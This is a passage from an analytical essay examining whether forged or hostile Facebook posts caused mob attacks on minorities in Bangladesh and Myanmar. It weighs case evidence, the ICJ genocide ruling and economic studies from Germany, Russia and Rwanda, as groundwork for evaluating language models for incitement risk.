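The Daily Star's *12 Buddhist Temples Torched, 50 Houses Smashed* reported that the police had escorted him and his mother to safety, and neighbours told the newspaper that they had seen the police take the two away at 11.30 that night. But later reports describe him as on the run or missing since the attack. The police filed eight cases in which they treat him as the main perpetrator.

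### Was there a post in Ramu at all?

Barua said somebody had tagged him in the picture, which would have linked it to his profile without him doing anything. A government commission could not determine whether he had put it there himself, someone had hacked his account, or the account in his name was fake. None of these possibilities rules out Manik's finding. For example, somebody could have tagged Barua and then doctored a screenshot to make him look worse.

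The commission also concluded that the attack was planned. It dated the tag to 18 September and reasoned that the organisers spent the next 11 days preparing. But Manik believed that the line showing that date in the screenshot was part of the forgery. The date is therefore poor evidence of when the planning began, unless the commission had another source for it. The trucks and the untouched Muslim houses are better evidence that somebody organised the attack.

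It is harder to say who was responsible for the attacks in Ramu. The commission named some local political leaders, madrasa teachers and Rohingya men. The home minister had blamed radical Islamists, Rohingya and the government's political opponents within four days, before any inquiry could have got very far. According to The Daily Star's *Violence in Ramu*, the police reportedly charged 385 people, including members of two opposition parties, the Bangladesh Nationalist Party (BNP) and the Islamist Jamaat-e-Islami. The government had an obvious interest in blaming its opponents. Jyotirmoy Barua, the lawyer who took the case to the High Court, blames several parties in The Daily Star's *In Ramu, kerosene was supplied by one party, trucks by another*.

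He also described videos in which attackers walk past police or other security personnel standing near the temples and set the buildings on fire. He said the personnel did not fire any tear gas. bdnews24.com's *Police were not late to react, claims IGP* reports that the national police chief denied his officers had reacted late. But the authorities removed the head of Ramu's police station, and a judicial inquiry later found that the local administration, the intelligence agencies and the police had failed to prevent the attacks.

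### Nasirnagar, Rangpur, Bhola and Cumilla

Four years after Ramu, crowds in Nasirnagar, in eastern Bangladesh, attacked Hindu homes and temples following an accusation against a fisherman called Rasraj Das. Global Voices' *There's a scary pattern of phony Facebook posts used as an excuse* (2016) pointed out the resemblance to Ramu. A suspicious news site had reported a fake Facebook post, protests had followed, and the local authorities had been ineffective. About a week after the main attack, residents had to fight off another attack on Hindu homes.

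The most widespread violence began in Cumilla in October 2021, during the Hindu festival of Durga Puja, when an image of a Quran in a Hindu place of worship went viral. *How Effectively Can BERT Models Interpret Context and Detect Bengali Communal Violent Text?* (Khondoker, Taufik and colleagues, 2025), a study of software for spotting incitement in Bangla, reports at least 150 injuries and attacks on 80 temples.

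The table compares these attacks with two that happened between them.

| Attack | Trigger post | Who made it, and was it genuine? | Who gathered the crowd | What the police did | Deaths and damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasirnagar, October 2016 | Image of a Hindu god placed over the Kaaba in Mecca, on the account of Rasraj Das | Fake, according to Global Voices; forensic tests found no sign that Das's phone had uploaded it | Islamic groups that held protest rallies | Arrested Das before the attack, but failed to protect his neighbours | No reported deaths; about 15 temples and more than 100 homes |
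| Rangpur, November 2017 | Post insulting Muhammad, on an account in the name of Titu Roy, a Hindu | Disputed; Roy's family said he could not read or write | Local protesters, after Friday prayers | Fired on the crowd and later arrested Roy | One man dead from police fire; about 30 Hindu homes burned or looted |
| Bhola, October 2019 | Messages insulting Muhammad, from the account of Biplob Chandra Baidya, a Hindu | Police said someone had hijacked the account | A religious group that called a rally | Held Baidya after he reported the hijacking; fired on the crowd | Four people dead from police fire; more than 100 injured |
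| Cumilla and other districts, October 2021 | Images of a Quran beside a Hindu statue | Genuine images of a staged scene; police said a Muslim man had put the Quran there | Different groups in each town | Arrested the man and another who had broadcast the scene on Facebook; fired on a crowd in Hajiganj | At least six deaths; 80 temples attacked, according to Khondoker and colleagues |

In Bhola, Baidya went to the police two days before the violence to report that he had lost control of his account. Officers detained two Muslim men in connection with the hijacking. The rally went ahead even though the police supported this innocent explanation. A correction may reach too few people, come from someone they don't trust, or make little difference to anyone who wants the rally for other reasons.

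In Rangpur and Bhola, the dead were members of the crowds whom police had shot. A count of the deaths that follow such posts should separate these from killings by mobs. Police gunfire may raise the death toll even when the mob has killed nobody, while a mob can burn down a neighbourhood if the police hold their fire, as in Ramu.

Cumilla also shows that a false accusation can rest on a real image. The Quran was beside the statue, but the accusation was false about who had put it there. One man had placed it at night, and another used his phone to spread the image. Within days there were attacks in several other districts. In Pirganj, in the north, a crowd burned Hindu homes after an accusation about a separate Facebook post.

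### The lynching of Dipu Chandra Das

On the night of 18 December 2025, a mob killed Dipu Chandra Das over a Facebook post that probably never existed. Das, a Hindu in his twenties, worked at a garment factory in Bhaluka, north of Dhaka. The mob beat him to death, tied his body to a tree and set it alight while people filmed. His killers accused him of insulting Muhammad, but The Week's *Hindu man beaten to death, set on fire by mob in Bangladesh* (2025) reports that the people questioned afterwards could not recall where or how he had done so.

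The Rapid Action Battalion (RAB), an elite police unit, investigated and said within two days that it had found no clear evidence of blasphemy, according to News On AIR's *No Evidence of Blasphemy in Mymensingh Lynching, Says Bangladesh RAB* (2025). NDTV reported that officials also found no evidence that Das had made derogatory remarks about religion on Facebook. In the opinion piece *Dipu Chandra Das and a tragedy of outrage without truth*, Alam complains that nobody had produced a post or a recording.

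What happened inside the factory seems to have decided Das's fate. RAB alleged that a floor manager had handed him to the mob when the manager should have called the police. Prothom Alo's *Dipu Das forced to resign and handed over to enraged mob* reports that the factory first made him resign. His brother told the newspaper that Das had been a quality supervisor there for two years, and said he did not know why they had killed him.

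A youth leader, Sharif Osman Hadi, died the same day, and protests broke out across the country, which may have made it easier to gather a crowd. But a spoken accusation was enough to get Das killed, and Facebook's known role began afterwards, when videos of the killing circulated.

### Attacks in 2026

In June 2026, police in Sunamganj, in the north-east, detained a young Hindu over an alleged Facebook post. Protesters took to the streets, and people vandalised a home and temples, according to India Blooms' *Tensions rise in Bangladesh after Hindu youth detained over Facebook post* (2026). It is unclear whether he wrote the post, and his detention doesn't show that he did, since the police in Nasirnagar and Bhola also detained men whose accounts someone else had probably used.

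Attackers also vandalised houses in the neighbouring district of Netrokona after two people were accused over Facebook posts. The Daily Star's *Two sued under CSA over Facebook posts in Netrokona; accused’s houses vandalised* (2026) reports that the authorities sent extra police and were trying to arrest the two suspects, who faced a case under the cyber security law. The attackers in both districts were angry about the alleged posts, but without knowing who wrote them, we can't tell whether they were more forgeries or real remarks that offended people.

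The killing in Debhata, in the south-western district of Satkhira, is much better documented. The victim's name, Wahiduzzaman Shamim, suggests he was Muslim, so such an accusation can endanger people outside the minorities too. On Monday 12 October 2026 a recording of him talking with his wife spread on Facebook, and people accused him of insulting religion in it. That day some of them tried to attack his house and beat him in a local market, according to bdnews24.com's *‘ধর্ম অবমাননা’* ("Insulting religion", 2026).

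On the Tuesday afternoon, a group dragged the young man out of a village doctor's surgery and beat him again. Police rescued him and took him to hospital. At about 8.40 that evening, 200 to 250 people arrived and tried to stop the staff from treating him. Police, auxiliaries and doctors tried to hold them back, but the crowd broke down a back door, beat him on the ward in front of other patients, and dragged him outside. He died on the way to a larger hospital. This account comes from the newspaper Manab Zamin's report *সাতক্ষীরায় ধর্ম অবমাননার অভিযোগে যুবককে পিটিয়ে হত্যা* ("Young man beaten to death in Satkhira over alleged insult to religion", 2026).

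His family said that he was mentally ill and had tried to kill himself a few days earlier. bdnews24.com's *সাতক্ষীরায় যুবককে পিটিয়ে হত্যা* (2026) reports that his brother called the accusation slander and said the killing was planned. This case at least involved a recording, unlike Das's. But the crowd's grievance came from a private conversation that somebody had leaked, so nobody had to write a message to create it.

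Facebook also helped to gather the attackers. In a Bangla opinion piece, Naser (2026) describes two live broadcasts in which Fazlul Haque Amini, now the main suspect, called people together. Naser remarks that organisers used to do this with loudspeakers. A live broadcast reaches farther than a loudspeaker, and viewers can see who is calling them. A video from that night also shows people in a procession urging others to go to the hospital where Shamim was lying.

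### What researchers and lawyers blame

One common explanation is impunity. In Ramu the authorities brought 19 cases and withdrew one. Ten years later the other 18 were still pending, and all the accused were free on bail. The public prosecutor told The Daily Star that witnesses did not come to court because many of the accused were their neighbours. He also said the victims had little interest in pursuing the cases because the government had built them new homes and temples. *12 years of Ramu attack* (Issu, 2024) found all 18 cases still stalled.

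The police have made arrests quickly in the recent killings. They held ten people within two days of Das's death. In Debhata they arrested Amini four days after the attack on the hospital, and the victim's brother filed a case against ten named people and at least 200 unnamed ones. But there were also hundreds of suspects after the Ramu attack, and no verdict for more than a decade. People deciding whether to join a mob have more reason to care about their chance of going to prison than about the number of suspects the police list.

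Party rivalry is another explanation. A local politician may gain from leading an angry crowd, or from letting one form and blaming an opponent for it. After the Nasirnagar attack, the Awami League, which then governed the country, suspended three of its own local leaders. In November 2026 a court sent a leader of the BNP's youth wing to police custody for three days over the Debhata killing (bdnews24.com, November 2026). Such cases show that party members come under suspicion, and sometimes that their own party thinks they behaved badly. They are much weaker evidence that a party planned an attack, because almost anybody with influence in a small town belongs to a party.

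Some scholars see land as a motive for the attacks. After the 1965 war between India and Pakistan, which then included Bangladesh, the state took property from Hindus it classed as enemies, and people with political connections later acquired much of it. The economist Abul Barkat has documented these losses. A neighbour who wants a Hindu family's land can gain if an attack frightens the family into selling cheaply or leaving for India. This gives some people a motive unrelated to the post. It explains less about Ramu, where the government rebuilt the houses and the community stayed, and there is no sign of it in the killing of Das at his workplace.

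These explanations can all be true of the same crowd. The accusation gives people with different motives a shared reason to turn up on the same evening. One man may want a plot of land and another may want to embarrass a rival, while most of the others sincerely believe someone has insulted their religion.

### False reports of killings

People also invent attacks, or attach the wrong images to real ones. After Das's death, people on X shared a video of a man pleading with the police and said it was Das's last. One post had more than 850,000 views. Alt News' *Dipu Chandra Das's last video* traced the clip to a Bangladeshi newspaper's Facebook page, which had published it a month before Das died. The man in it was a student in Dhaka.

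Tajinder Bagga, an official in the youth wing of India's governing party, posted a video with the claim that the police had handed Das to the mob. BOOM, another Indian fact-checking site, examined the video. According to RAB, a factory manager handed him over. The false version would mislead anyone trying to learn from the case, because it presents a workplace failure as complicity by the state.

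In September 2026 another video circulated with the claim that Muslims had beaten a Hindu called Partha Biswas to death in Patiya, in the south-east. Anika K (2026), in *Fact-Check*, found that the video was from 2024 and showed people attacking an army vehicle outside a police station. The police had arrested Biswas over an alleged insult to Muhammad on Facebook, a crowd had surrounded the station to demand his punishment, and a rumour had spread that the army vehicle was carrying him away. There is no report that he died, and police in 2026 called the claim a distortion of the old incident.

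Such stories are easy to believe because they closely resemble real killings. In India they may stir up anger against Muslims, and in Bangladesh they give people who want to deny the violence an excuse to dismiss genuine reports. The account of each attack in this section relies on more than a viral video.

### How Bangladesh differs from Myanmar

In Myanmar the army ran a network of covert pages that published hate speech for months, and its soldiers then carried out most of the killing. Nothing comparable has come to light in the Bangladeshi cases. The accusation in Ramu came from a repair shop, the one in Debhata came from a leaked conversation, and the attackers were mostly civilians. Officials stood by, arrived late or lost control, though in Debhata they tried to protect the victim. The Mandalay riot of 2014 is the closest match among the episodes in Myanmar, because it involved a false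 accusation against a named man and suspiciously well-equipped attackers.

Speed is another difference from Myanmar. The attack in Ramu began the evening the screenshot appeared, and the crowd in Debhata killed Shamim the day after the recording spread. Facebook took four days to stop the chain messages in Myanmar, which would have been too late in both places.

A single post was often enough to trigger an attack, but its readers already had opinions about the people it accused. Some Facebook pages in Bangladesh steadily try to shape those opinions. Dismislab, a Bangladeshi research group, studied pages that promote a conspiracy theory that Hindu men seduce Muslim women to convert them. It found 288 posts on 23 pages between June and August 2026 that exposed personal details of people accused of interfaith relationships, according to bdnews24.com's *‘I live like a thief’* (2026). Of the 194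 distinct posts among them, nearly a third gave an address. Dismislab interviewed 12 of the people whose phone numbers appeared. All of them denied the accusation, and one said that thousands of people had believed the lie within the first 24 hours.

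## How strong is the evidence that posts caused the killings?

Hostile posts preceded nearly all the attacks in Myanmar and Bangladesh that people blame on Facebook. Some people who say that posts caused the killings mean only that the posts came first. Others mean that the posts made an attack more likely, or that it would never have happened without them. Evidence that the posts came first does not establish either of these stronger claims, but writers can easily treat it as if it did.

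It is usually clear that the posts came before the violence, but this does little by itself to prove that they caused it. In Ramu, witnesses saw people passing round the screenshot before the crowd set off. IIMM, the UN's evidence-gathering body for Myanmar, found that the army's covert pages published hate speech in the weeks before the army's main campaign. But decades of official discrimination and an attack by Rohingya militants also came before the killings in Rakhine State. In the lynching of Dipu Chandra Das, even the order of events is in doubt, because nobody has produced the post he was supposed to have written.

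Finding out whether posts made attacks more likely is harder, and even that would not show whether a particular attack depended on a post. Suppose each of ten towns has a one in ten chance of a riot this year, and a rumour raises the chance to three in ten. On average, there will be three riots instead of one. The rumour is responsible for two of them, but nobody can tell which two, and in each town the person who spread it can argue that a riot might have happened anyway.

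The case for testing language models requires only that posts made violence more likely. The ten towns satisfy its first premise, that posts contributed to the attacks, even though nobody can show that the rumour caused any particular riot. McLaughlin's claim that Mandalay would have had no riots without Facebook is stronger than the argument needs. The campaigner Mark Farmaner's opposite claim about Rakhine doesn't refute the argument, because even if he is right about the campaign as a whole, posts could still have drawn more civilians into it.

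### Working back from attacks to posts

Journalists and investigators usually start with an attack and look back for a post. This is a sensible way to find out what happened in one town, but a poor measure of how dangerous posts are, because it leaves out the posts that led to no violence.

The table shows two imaginary provinces with 1,000 villages each. In each province, crowds attack ten villages in a month, and an accusation had been circulating on Facebook in nine of the ten.

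| Province | Villages with an accusation | Attacks there | Villages without one | Attacks there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 900 | 9 (1%) | 100 | 1 (1%) |
| South | 100 | 9 (9%) | 900 | 1 (0.1%) |

A reporter who visited only the ten attacked villages in each province would report from both that nine in ten attacks began with a Facebook post. In the north, that figure is no evidence that posts caused attacks, because the risk was 1 per cent with or without an accusation. In the south, a village with an accusation was 81 times as likely to be attacked as a village without one. To see this difference, the reporter would also have to count the villages that were not attacked.

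For general abuse of Muslims, Myanmar in 2017 was probably more like the north, because such posts were everywhere. The chain messages of that September were more specific. They spread throughout a country with more than 300 townships, and violence followed in only a few places. The messages may still have contributed to it. If violence of that kind was normally very rare, even three incidents within days could be a large increase, but we would need to know the normal rate to tell.

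Bangladesh may be closer to the south. An accusation of blasphemy against a named neighbour is much rarer than a general insult, so a larger share of such accusations could end in violence. But an accusation that ends in an apology or a deleted account seldom makes the national news, and without a count of those, any estimate of the share is a guess. Dismislab's list of posts exposing people accused of interfaith relationships starts with the posts rather than the violence, so somebody could use a list like it to find out what happened to each person named.

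Hindsight further weakens the evidence, because police and reporters search for a post that might explain an attack, but nobody searches in towns that stayed peaceful. The attackers also have a reason to say there was a post, since it makes them look provoked.

Planning also makes it hard to tell whether a post caused the violence. If organisers in Ramu had already decided to burn the temples and then arranged for an insulting picture to appear, the plan explains why the picture came before the fire. The picture's effect depends on what they could have done without it. They might have found another pretext the following week, or failed to attract more than a few dozen men.

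The evidence can also understate the effect of posts. Investigators can miss a post that its author has deleted, or a Facebook rumour that reached the crowd by word of mouth. Tracing a riot back to one trigger post leaves out any effect that years of hostile posts had on the people who read it. And some posts might have led to an attack if the police had not arrived in time.

Detailed evidence from a single case can also partly make up for the missing counts. In Ramu, the crowd gathered within hours near the shop where the screenshot was on display, and attacked the accused man's religious community. That is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Most people in such a crowd would name the accusation if asked why they had come. This is good evidence that the accusation helped bring about the attack, but much weaker evidence that no attack would have happened without it.

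### What the UN investigators concluded

People who claim that Facebook caused the violence usually cite the UN Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar, which the Human Rights Council set up in March 2017. In its main report, from September 2018, the mission wrote that "the role of social media is significant". It called Facebook a useful instrument for people who wanted to spread hate, in a country where most users thought of Facebook as the internet. It also called the company's response slow and ineffective.

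The mission was much more reserved about cause and effect. It wrote that the extent to which Facebook posts had "led to real-world discrimination and violence must be independently and thoroughly examined", and regretted that Facebook could not provide figures for Myanmar on the spread of hate speech. In its longer report of detailed findings, the mission went a little further, saying it had no doubt that hate speech, on Facebook as elsewhere, had raised tension and helped to create a climate in which people may become more receptive to calls for violence. It did not quantify that likelihood.

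Writers often call social media's role in Myanmar "determining" as well as "significant". The mission's chairman, Marzuki Darusman, used the stronger word when he briefed reporters in March 2018, six months before the report. Matt Schissler, the academic who had warned Facebook's staff about Myanmar in 2015, uses both words when he summarises the mission's view of Facebook's role in the genocide, and for "determining" he cites a Reuters story about Darusman's briefing. The mission's own conclusion on social media does not use the word. It comes in a passage about hate speech and leaves open what effect social media had on the violence.

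The independent examination that the mission asked for would have had to track what people did after reading the posts. IIMM's later study of the army's pages did not do this.

### Is hate speech the wrong place to look?

Schissler accepts that the common belief in Facebook's role has a basis, but he calls the standard account "extremely narrow". With rare exceptions, he says, researchers have examined only content that shows the victims in a bad light, whether it insults the Rohingya, spreads lies about them or presents them as foreigners plotting to conquer the country. He adds that people now use Myanmar as a template to explain violence elsewhere and to argue for solutions to the problems of other technologies, including artificial intelligence.

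The template leaves out material such as the wounded sniper's page, which the army's covert operation took over, and the coverage of frightened Buddhists and Hindus, many of whom really had fled their homes. This material could convince a reader that brave soldiers were defending the nation, even if none of it insulted the Rohingya. Schissler also cites the scholar Elliott Prasse-Freeman's work on "hate bait", posts that are not hate speech but still lead readers to associate the Rohingya with hatred and danger.

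If Schissler is right, researchers who counted only hate speech could find that it had little effect and still be wrong to conclude that Facebook was not to blame, because other posts on the site may have contributed to the violence. They could also wrongly blame hate speech for the effect of other posts. Even if a study showed that Facebook's arrival in a township increased support for the army, it would not show whether the slurs, the posts about the sniper or the posts about displaced families had persuaded people.

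Defenders of the usual focus can answer that it is partly practical. A company can delete a false rumour about a planned attack, but few people would want it to delete sympathy for a wounded soldier or for people who have lost their homes. Defenders can also point out that his argument is about the genocide, and that the narrow account fits the mobs rather well. In Mandalay and Ramu, the occasion for the attack was a false accusation, which is plainly misinformation. Amnesty International has already looked beyond individual posts to the software that ranks them, although the posts it says the software promoted were still mostly attacks on the Rohingya.

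The wider account is also harder to test. If every post that made the army look good counts as a contribution, then so does almost everything on Myanmar's Facebook in 2017, and it is difficult to say what evidence would count against the theory. Schissler has probably identified a gap in the story of Rakhine, but filling it would require evidence of how pro-army posts affected their readers, which is as scarce as evidence of how hateful posts did.

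### The judgment of November 2026

The International Court of Justice ruled on The Gambia's case against Myanmar on 19 November 2026. It found genocide by nine votes to six, its first such finding against any state. According to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, the court accepted that Myanmar's operations had killed at least 10,000 people and partly or wholly destroyed about 392 villages.

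The Gambia cited Facebook posts in its case. At the hearings in January, one of its lawyers, Jessica Jones, described a video that had appeared on the site in August 2017. She said a soldier in the video gave "clear encouragement of genocidal violence" (UN News, *Myanmar’s Rohingya people called ‘Muslim dogs’ before attacks, ICJ hears*, 2026). *The Concluding Stage of The Gambia v Myanmar Genocide Case* (Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect, 2026) reports that The Gambia also relied on IIMM's analysis of the army's posts.

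EJIL: Talk!'s *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (2026), by the international lawyer Marko Milanovic, explains that the court demands "fully conclusive" evidence of genocide, which in practice hardly differs from proof beyond reasonable doubt. The judges gave considerable weight to reports from the UN's IIMM, which collects evidence with that criminal standard in mind. They considered the methods of the UN's Fact-Finding Mission rigorous but treated its findings with some caution, because the mission had needed only reasonable grounds to believe them.

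This makes it harder to dispute that the army ran a secret network of pages and used it to publish hate speech, but it doesn't show how those pages affected their readers.

The court used hate speech mainly as evidence of Myanmar's intent. Genocide requires an intent to destroy a group, at least in part, and states seldom announce that intent, so judges infer it from conduct. The court also considered discriminatory laws, sexual violence, and the burning of Rohingya villages while neighbouring ones stayed untouched.

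Speech can be excellent evidence of intent without causing anything. Suppose a farmer writes in his diary that he will burn down his neighbour's barn, and a week later he does. The diary would help to convict him, but nobody would say it caused the fire. Other people read an army's posts, so the posts might also have had effects, but they are equally good evidence of intent whether or not they did.

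*International Court of Justice's judgment on Myanmar's genocide of Rohingya people* (deHahn, 2026) quotes the judges as finding that Myanmar had portrayed the Rohingya as subhuman and as a violent threat, "thus contributing to a climate" in which people might target the group for destruction. The Fact-Finding Mission had said something very similar eight years earlier. The judges' finding supports the view that the propaganda made violence more likely. But deHahn presents the passage as a comment on Myanmar's discriminatory laws and policies as well as its hate speech, so it doesn't single out Facebook. It also doesn't show whether the contribution was large or small.

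Six judges dissented from the finding of genocide. They had no doubt that Myanmar's forces had committed grave abuses, but thought that forced displacement or collective punishment could also reasonably explain what the forces did. EJIL: Talk!'s *Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) reports their view that, even if all the evidence were taken as proved, intent to destroy the group was not the only reasonable inference. They disagreed with the majority about the army's intent, so their dissent gives no new reason to think the posts were harmless.

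### Why the finding on incitement leaves causation open

The court found by 14 votes to one, with only Judge Hmoud against, that Myanmar had not breached the ban on direct and public incitement to genocide. Accounts differ over the role of private persons in this finding. *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained* says the court found that Myanmar had not incited them to commit genocide. Other summaries describe them as the speakers, and say the question was whether Myanmar was responsible for incitement by its civilians.

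Neither version is a ruling that Facebook posts were harmless. Incitement is an inchoate crime, so causing a killing is not one of its elements, and a finding against Myanmar would also have left causation open. We can't tell from the vote alone which element the judges found missing. They may, for example, have thought the statements too vague to be direct, or the link to private persons too weak. In either case, the posts could still have led to many deaths.

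The judges accepted that civilians had taken part in the violence, since they held Myanmar responsible for failing to restrain those who joined its forces. They did not have to decide why the civilians joined. A man who followed soldiers into a village may have been motivated by propaganda or by the chance to steal cattle.

The court also did not judge Facebook. Only states can be parties to its cases, so Facebook's owner, Meta, was not there to defend itself. The day before the ruling, the Myanmar Internet Project's *Ahead of the ICJ Judgement* (2026) called the atrocities a reminder of the "devastating consequences" when platforms fail to prevent organised hate. The campaigners may be right, but the judgment is about Myanmar's duties under the Genocide Convention.

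Rohingya refugees sued Meta in California in December 2021 for more than $150 billion, and lawyers in Britain announced a parallel claim at the same time. Neither is known to have led to a ruling on whether Facebook posts caused the killings.

### Evidence from Germany, Russia and Rwanda

The ideal experiment would show hateful posts in randomly chosen towns, then compare the number of attacks there with the number in other towns. Running it would be unethical, so economists have instead looked for cases where some places happened to be more exposed to a medium than others, for reasons unrelated to how violent they already were.

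*Fanning the Flames of Hate* (2021), by Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz, examines 3,335 anti-refugee incidents in Germany, where about a million asylum seekers arrived in 2015 and 2016. The incidents ranged from property damage to assault and arson. For each week, Müller and Schwarz counted the posts about refugees on the Facebook page of the far-right party Alternative für Deutschland (AfD). They also estimated how many people in each municipality used that page. In weeks with many such posts, attacks rose more in municipalities with many users of the page than in otherwise similar ones with few.

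This could still be a coincidence of timing. A crime in the news might anger the same towns that like the AfD and, in the same week, fill the party's page with posts about refugees. Müller and Schwarz therefore looked at what happened when local internet faults or wider Facebook failures kept people off the site. The outages didn't change the news or a town's prejudices, but the link between posts and attacks largely disappeared. In a working-paper version of the study, they estimated that there would have been about 13 per cent fewer attacks without the anti-refugee posts.

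The outages are the best part of the design, but they were short and fairly rare, so the estimates based on them are imprecise. The measure of local exposure comes from users who made their location public, and they may not be typical. The data also can't show whether any attacker had read a post. An outage stops people from arranging to meet as well as from reading propaganda, so if attacks fall when Facebook goes down, the posts may have been persuading people, or the site may have helped already persuaded people find one another.

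*Social Media and Xenophobia* (2019), by Leonardo Bursztyn, Georgy Egorov, Ruben Enikolopov and Maria Petrova, addresses that ambiguity by studying VK, a Russian network similar to Facebook. Pavel Durov founded VK in 2006 when he was at St Petersburg State University, and many of its first users were fellow students, who brought in friends from home. By chance, some cities had sent more students to the university in Durov's own years than in the years just before or after. VK caught on sooner in those cities and gained more users there than elsewhere.

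Bursztyn and his colleagues compared this with records of ethnic hate crimes from 2007 to 2015. VK made a difference only where nationalism was already strong, which they measured by the vote for the party Rodina in 2003, before VK existed. Among the cities where Rodina had done best, those with 10 per cent more VK users had about 20 per cent more hate crimes. They found no effect in the cities where Rodina had done worst.

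The increase was larger for crimes with several attackers than for crimes by one person, which suggests that VK helped people act together. It also seems to have changed people's attitudes. Using a survey that let people reveal hostility to other ethnic groups without openly admitting it, the economists found that VK had made young and less educated people more hostile.

The study measures the effect of VK as a whole, so it cannot show how much of the harm came from hateful posts. The crime records rely heavily on reports from the press and activists, and crimes might be reported more often in cities with more VK users. More reporting would not easily explain why the increase appeared only in nationalist cities.

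Rwanda, unlike either country, was in the middle of mass killing in 1994. Over about a hundred days, extremists from the Hutu majority killed at least half a million people, most of them from the Tutsi minority. The radio station RTLM encouraged the killing. In *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014), David Yanagizawa-Drott compared RTLM reception in each village with the number of its people whom local courts later prosecuted for taking part. He relied on Rwanda's many hills, which could block the signal to one village while another at the same distance from the transmitter received it clearly.

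He attributed about 51,000 perpetrators to the station, or roughly 10 per cent of all participation, and nearly a third of the violence by militias and other organised groups. Much of the effect on these groups was indirect, because when broadcasts drew people into a militia in one village, people in neighbouring villages became more likely to join in.

Prosecutions are an imperfect measure of who killed, and people with good reception may not have been listening. The political scientist Scott Straus, who had interviewed convicted perpetrators in Rwandan prisons, argued in 2007 that radio mattered less than people believed. Most of the men described pressure from neighbours and local leaders who came to fetch them. This conflicts less than it seems to with the estimate that radio accounts for a tenth of the participation. On that estimate, nine in ten perpetrators would have taken part without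 radio, and some of the rest would have joined because a neighbour who had heard the broadcasts came to their door.

### How far these findings carry over

All three studies support the view that a medium carrying hostile messages can increase violence against a minority. In the German and Rwandan estimates, the medium accounts for a tenth of the violence or a little more. That is a very large number of victims in a genocide, though it also means that most of the violence had other causes. However, three well-known papers with striking results are a selected sample. A study that found no effect would have been harder to publish, and fewer people would remember it.

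These studies also measure the effect of exposure to a whole medium or a stream of messages, not the effect of one more hateful post on an audience that already has many.

No well-known study like these covers Myanmar or Bangladesh, though one might be possible. After 2014, mobile coverage reached some townships in Myanmar earlier than others, so a researcher could check whether anti-Muslim violence rose sooner in the places that came online first. But the companies presumably built their first masts in busy towns, where riots may be more likely anyway because there are more people and more shops to loot. There were also few riots to compare, so any pattern could easily be due to chance.

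Government shutdowns of Facebook are usually a poor substitute for the German outages as evidence. Technical faults happen at random, but a government blocks Facebook because violence has already broken out, and it tends to send in the police at the same time, as in Mandalay in 2014. The block there began on the third day, when the riot might also have been subsiding on its own.

The foreign evidence fits Bangladesh better than Myanmar. Civilian groups carry out most of the attacks in Bangladesh, in places where some people already resent the minority, and the Russian study found the largest effects under those conditions. Together with the close timing in the individual cases, this makes it likely that accusations on Facebook have increased the number of attacks, though by how many is unknown. Some of the crowds would have gathered without Facebook, since a spoken accusation was enough to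 get Das killed.

The same reasoning applies, with less confidence, to the riot in Mandalay and the attacks that followed the chain messages, because there are so few cases and because outsiders may have organised the Mandalay attackers. It applies least well to the army's operations in Rakhine, which account for nearly all the deaths, because soldiers there acted under orders. Rwanda shows that propaganda can increase killing even when the state is behind the violence, but the study measured how many people joined in, and the Burmese generals had less need for civilians to join because they already had an army. For posts to have raised the death toll in Rakhine, they would have had to make soldiers more brutal, bring out more civilians to help them, or persuade the generals that the public would accept the operations. All three effects are plausible, and there is testimony for each, but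 nobody has measured their size.

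## Was hateful content ever in short supply?

Even if Facebook posts led to some of the attacks, more posts would not necessarily have led to more attacks. Another hundred rumours will make little difference in a town that already has more than anyone can read. The case for incitement evaluations therefore needs its second premise, that a shortage of content limited the violence in Myanmar and Bangladesh or could limit it elsewhere. One way to check this is to examine what each stage of the causal chain required of the people behind the violence.

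### Making the content

Myanmar had plenty of anti-Muslim feeling before most people there had a phone. Crisis Group lists serious riots in the 1930s, the 1960s and 2001. The 2001 riots were partly a reaction to a real event, the Taliban's destruction of the Bamiyan Buddhas, two giant statues in Afghanistan.

In November 2014, a research centre sent local volunteers to talk with 220 people in six areas where there had been communal violence. *This is Not Who We Are* (Kirkham, 2015) collects what they heard. People remembered pamphlets, CDs, songs and sermons against Muslims in the weeks before the attacks. A driver in the town of Meiktila said that loudspeakers spread hate speech from morning to evening. In Sittwe, the capital of Rakhine State, people had heard so many rumours that they did not believe the warnings when violence really was coming.

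Online material was just as easy to find. Reuters' *Inside Facebook’s Myanmar Operation* describes anti-Muslim posts that had been on the site for up to six years, so they did not need replacing. Hateful content has remained available since. Burma Human Rights Network's *Hate Speech Against Muslims, Rohingya, and Women Surged in 2025* (2026) records 943 instances on Telegram, Facebook and TikTok in one year. The total must be much higher, because monitors record only what they come across.

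One person could usually make a trigger post in a few minutes. The forger in Ramu needed a screenshot and some basic editing. No post seems to have prompted the men who killed Dipu Chandra Das. In Meiktila in 2013, a quarrel in a gold shop led to two days of riots that killed at least 44 people.

Some people in Kirkham's study believed that the instigators had gone to far more trouble. They said that in one place somebody spent five days plying a Muslim man, a known alcoholic, with drink and then pressed him into wrecking a Buddhist monastery. This is hearsay, but if it is true, convincing provocations may have been scarcer than rumours, since nobody would spend five days arranging a real crime if an invented one worked as well.

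The main case in which producing content took a lot of labour is the Burmese army's covert operation, which had a staff of up to 700. Two of Mozur's informants said that some of the staff had low morale, partly because they had to spread baseless rumours about people such as Aung San Suu Kyi. A language model will write such rumours unless its developer trains it to refuse.

But hate speech can't have taken up most of the staff's time. The 10,485 items that IIMM found in half a year come to about 15 for each of 700 people, and the pages often reposted one another's material. This comparison is rough, because the army also ran other pages. Much of the work was running celebrity and news pages to gain followers, and picking fights in the comments. A model could do a lot of that too, and most of the celebrity news would be harmless on its own.

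The army could also order more soldiers to write posts, so it is doubtful that labour limited even this operation. A nationalist group with five volunteers could not have done the same, so text that took little labour to produce would have made more difference to that group than to the army.

### Trust and reach

A rumour spreads further if someone people trust repeats it. In Mandalay, Myanmar, that was the monk Wirathu, who had spent years building his following. The forged screenshot in Ramu, Bangladesh, seemed to show the accused man's own profile, so the two men in the repair shop didn't need a cleric to vouch for it. A forger could gain credibility this way with far less effort than Wirathu had, among people who didn't know how easy it is to doctor a screenshot.

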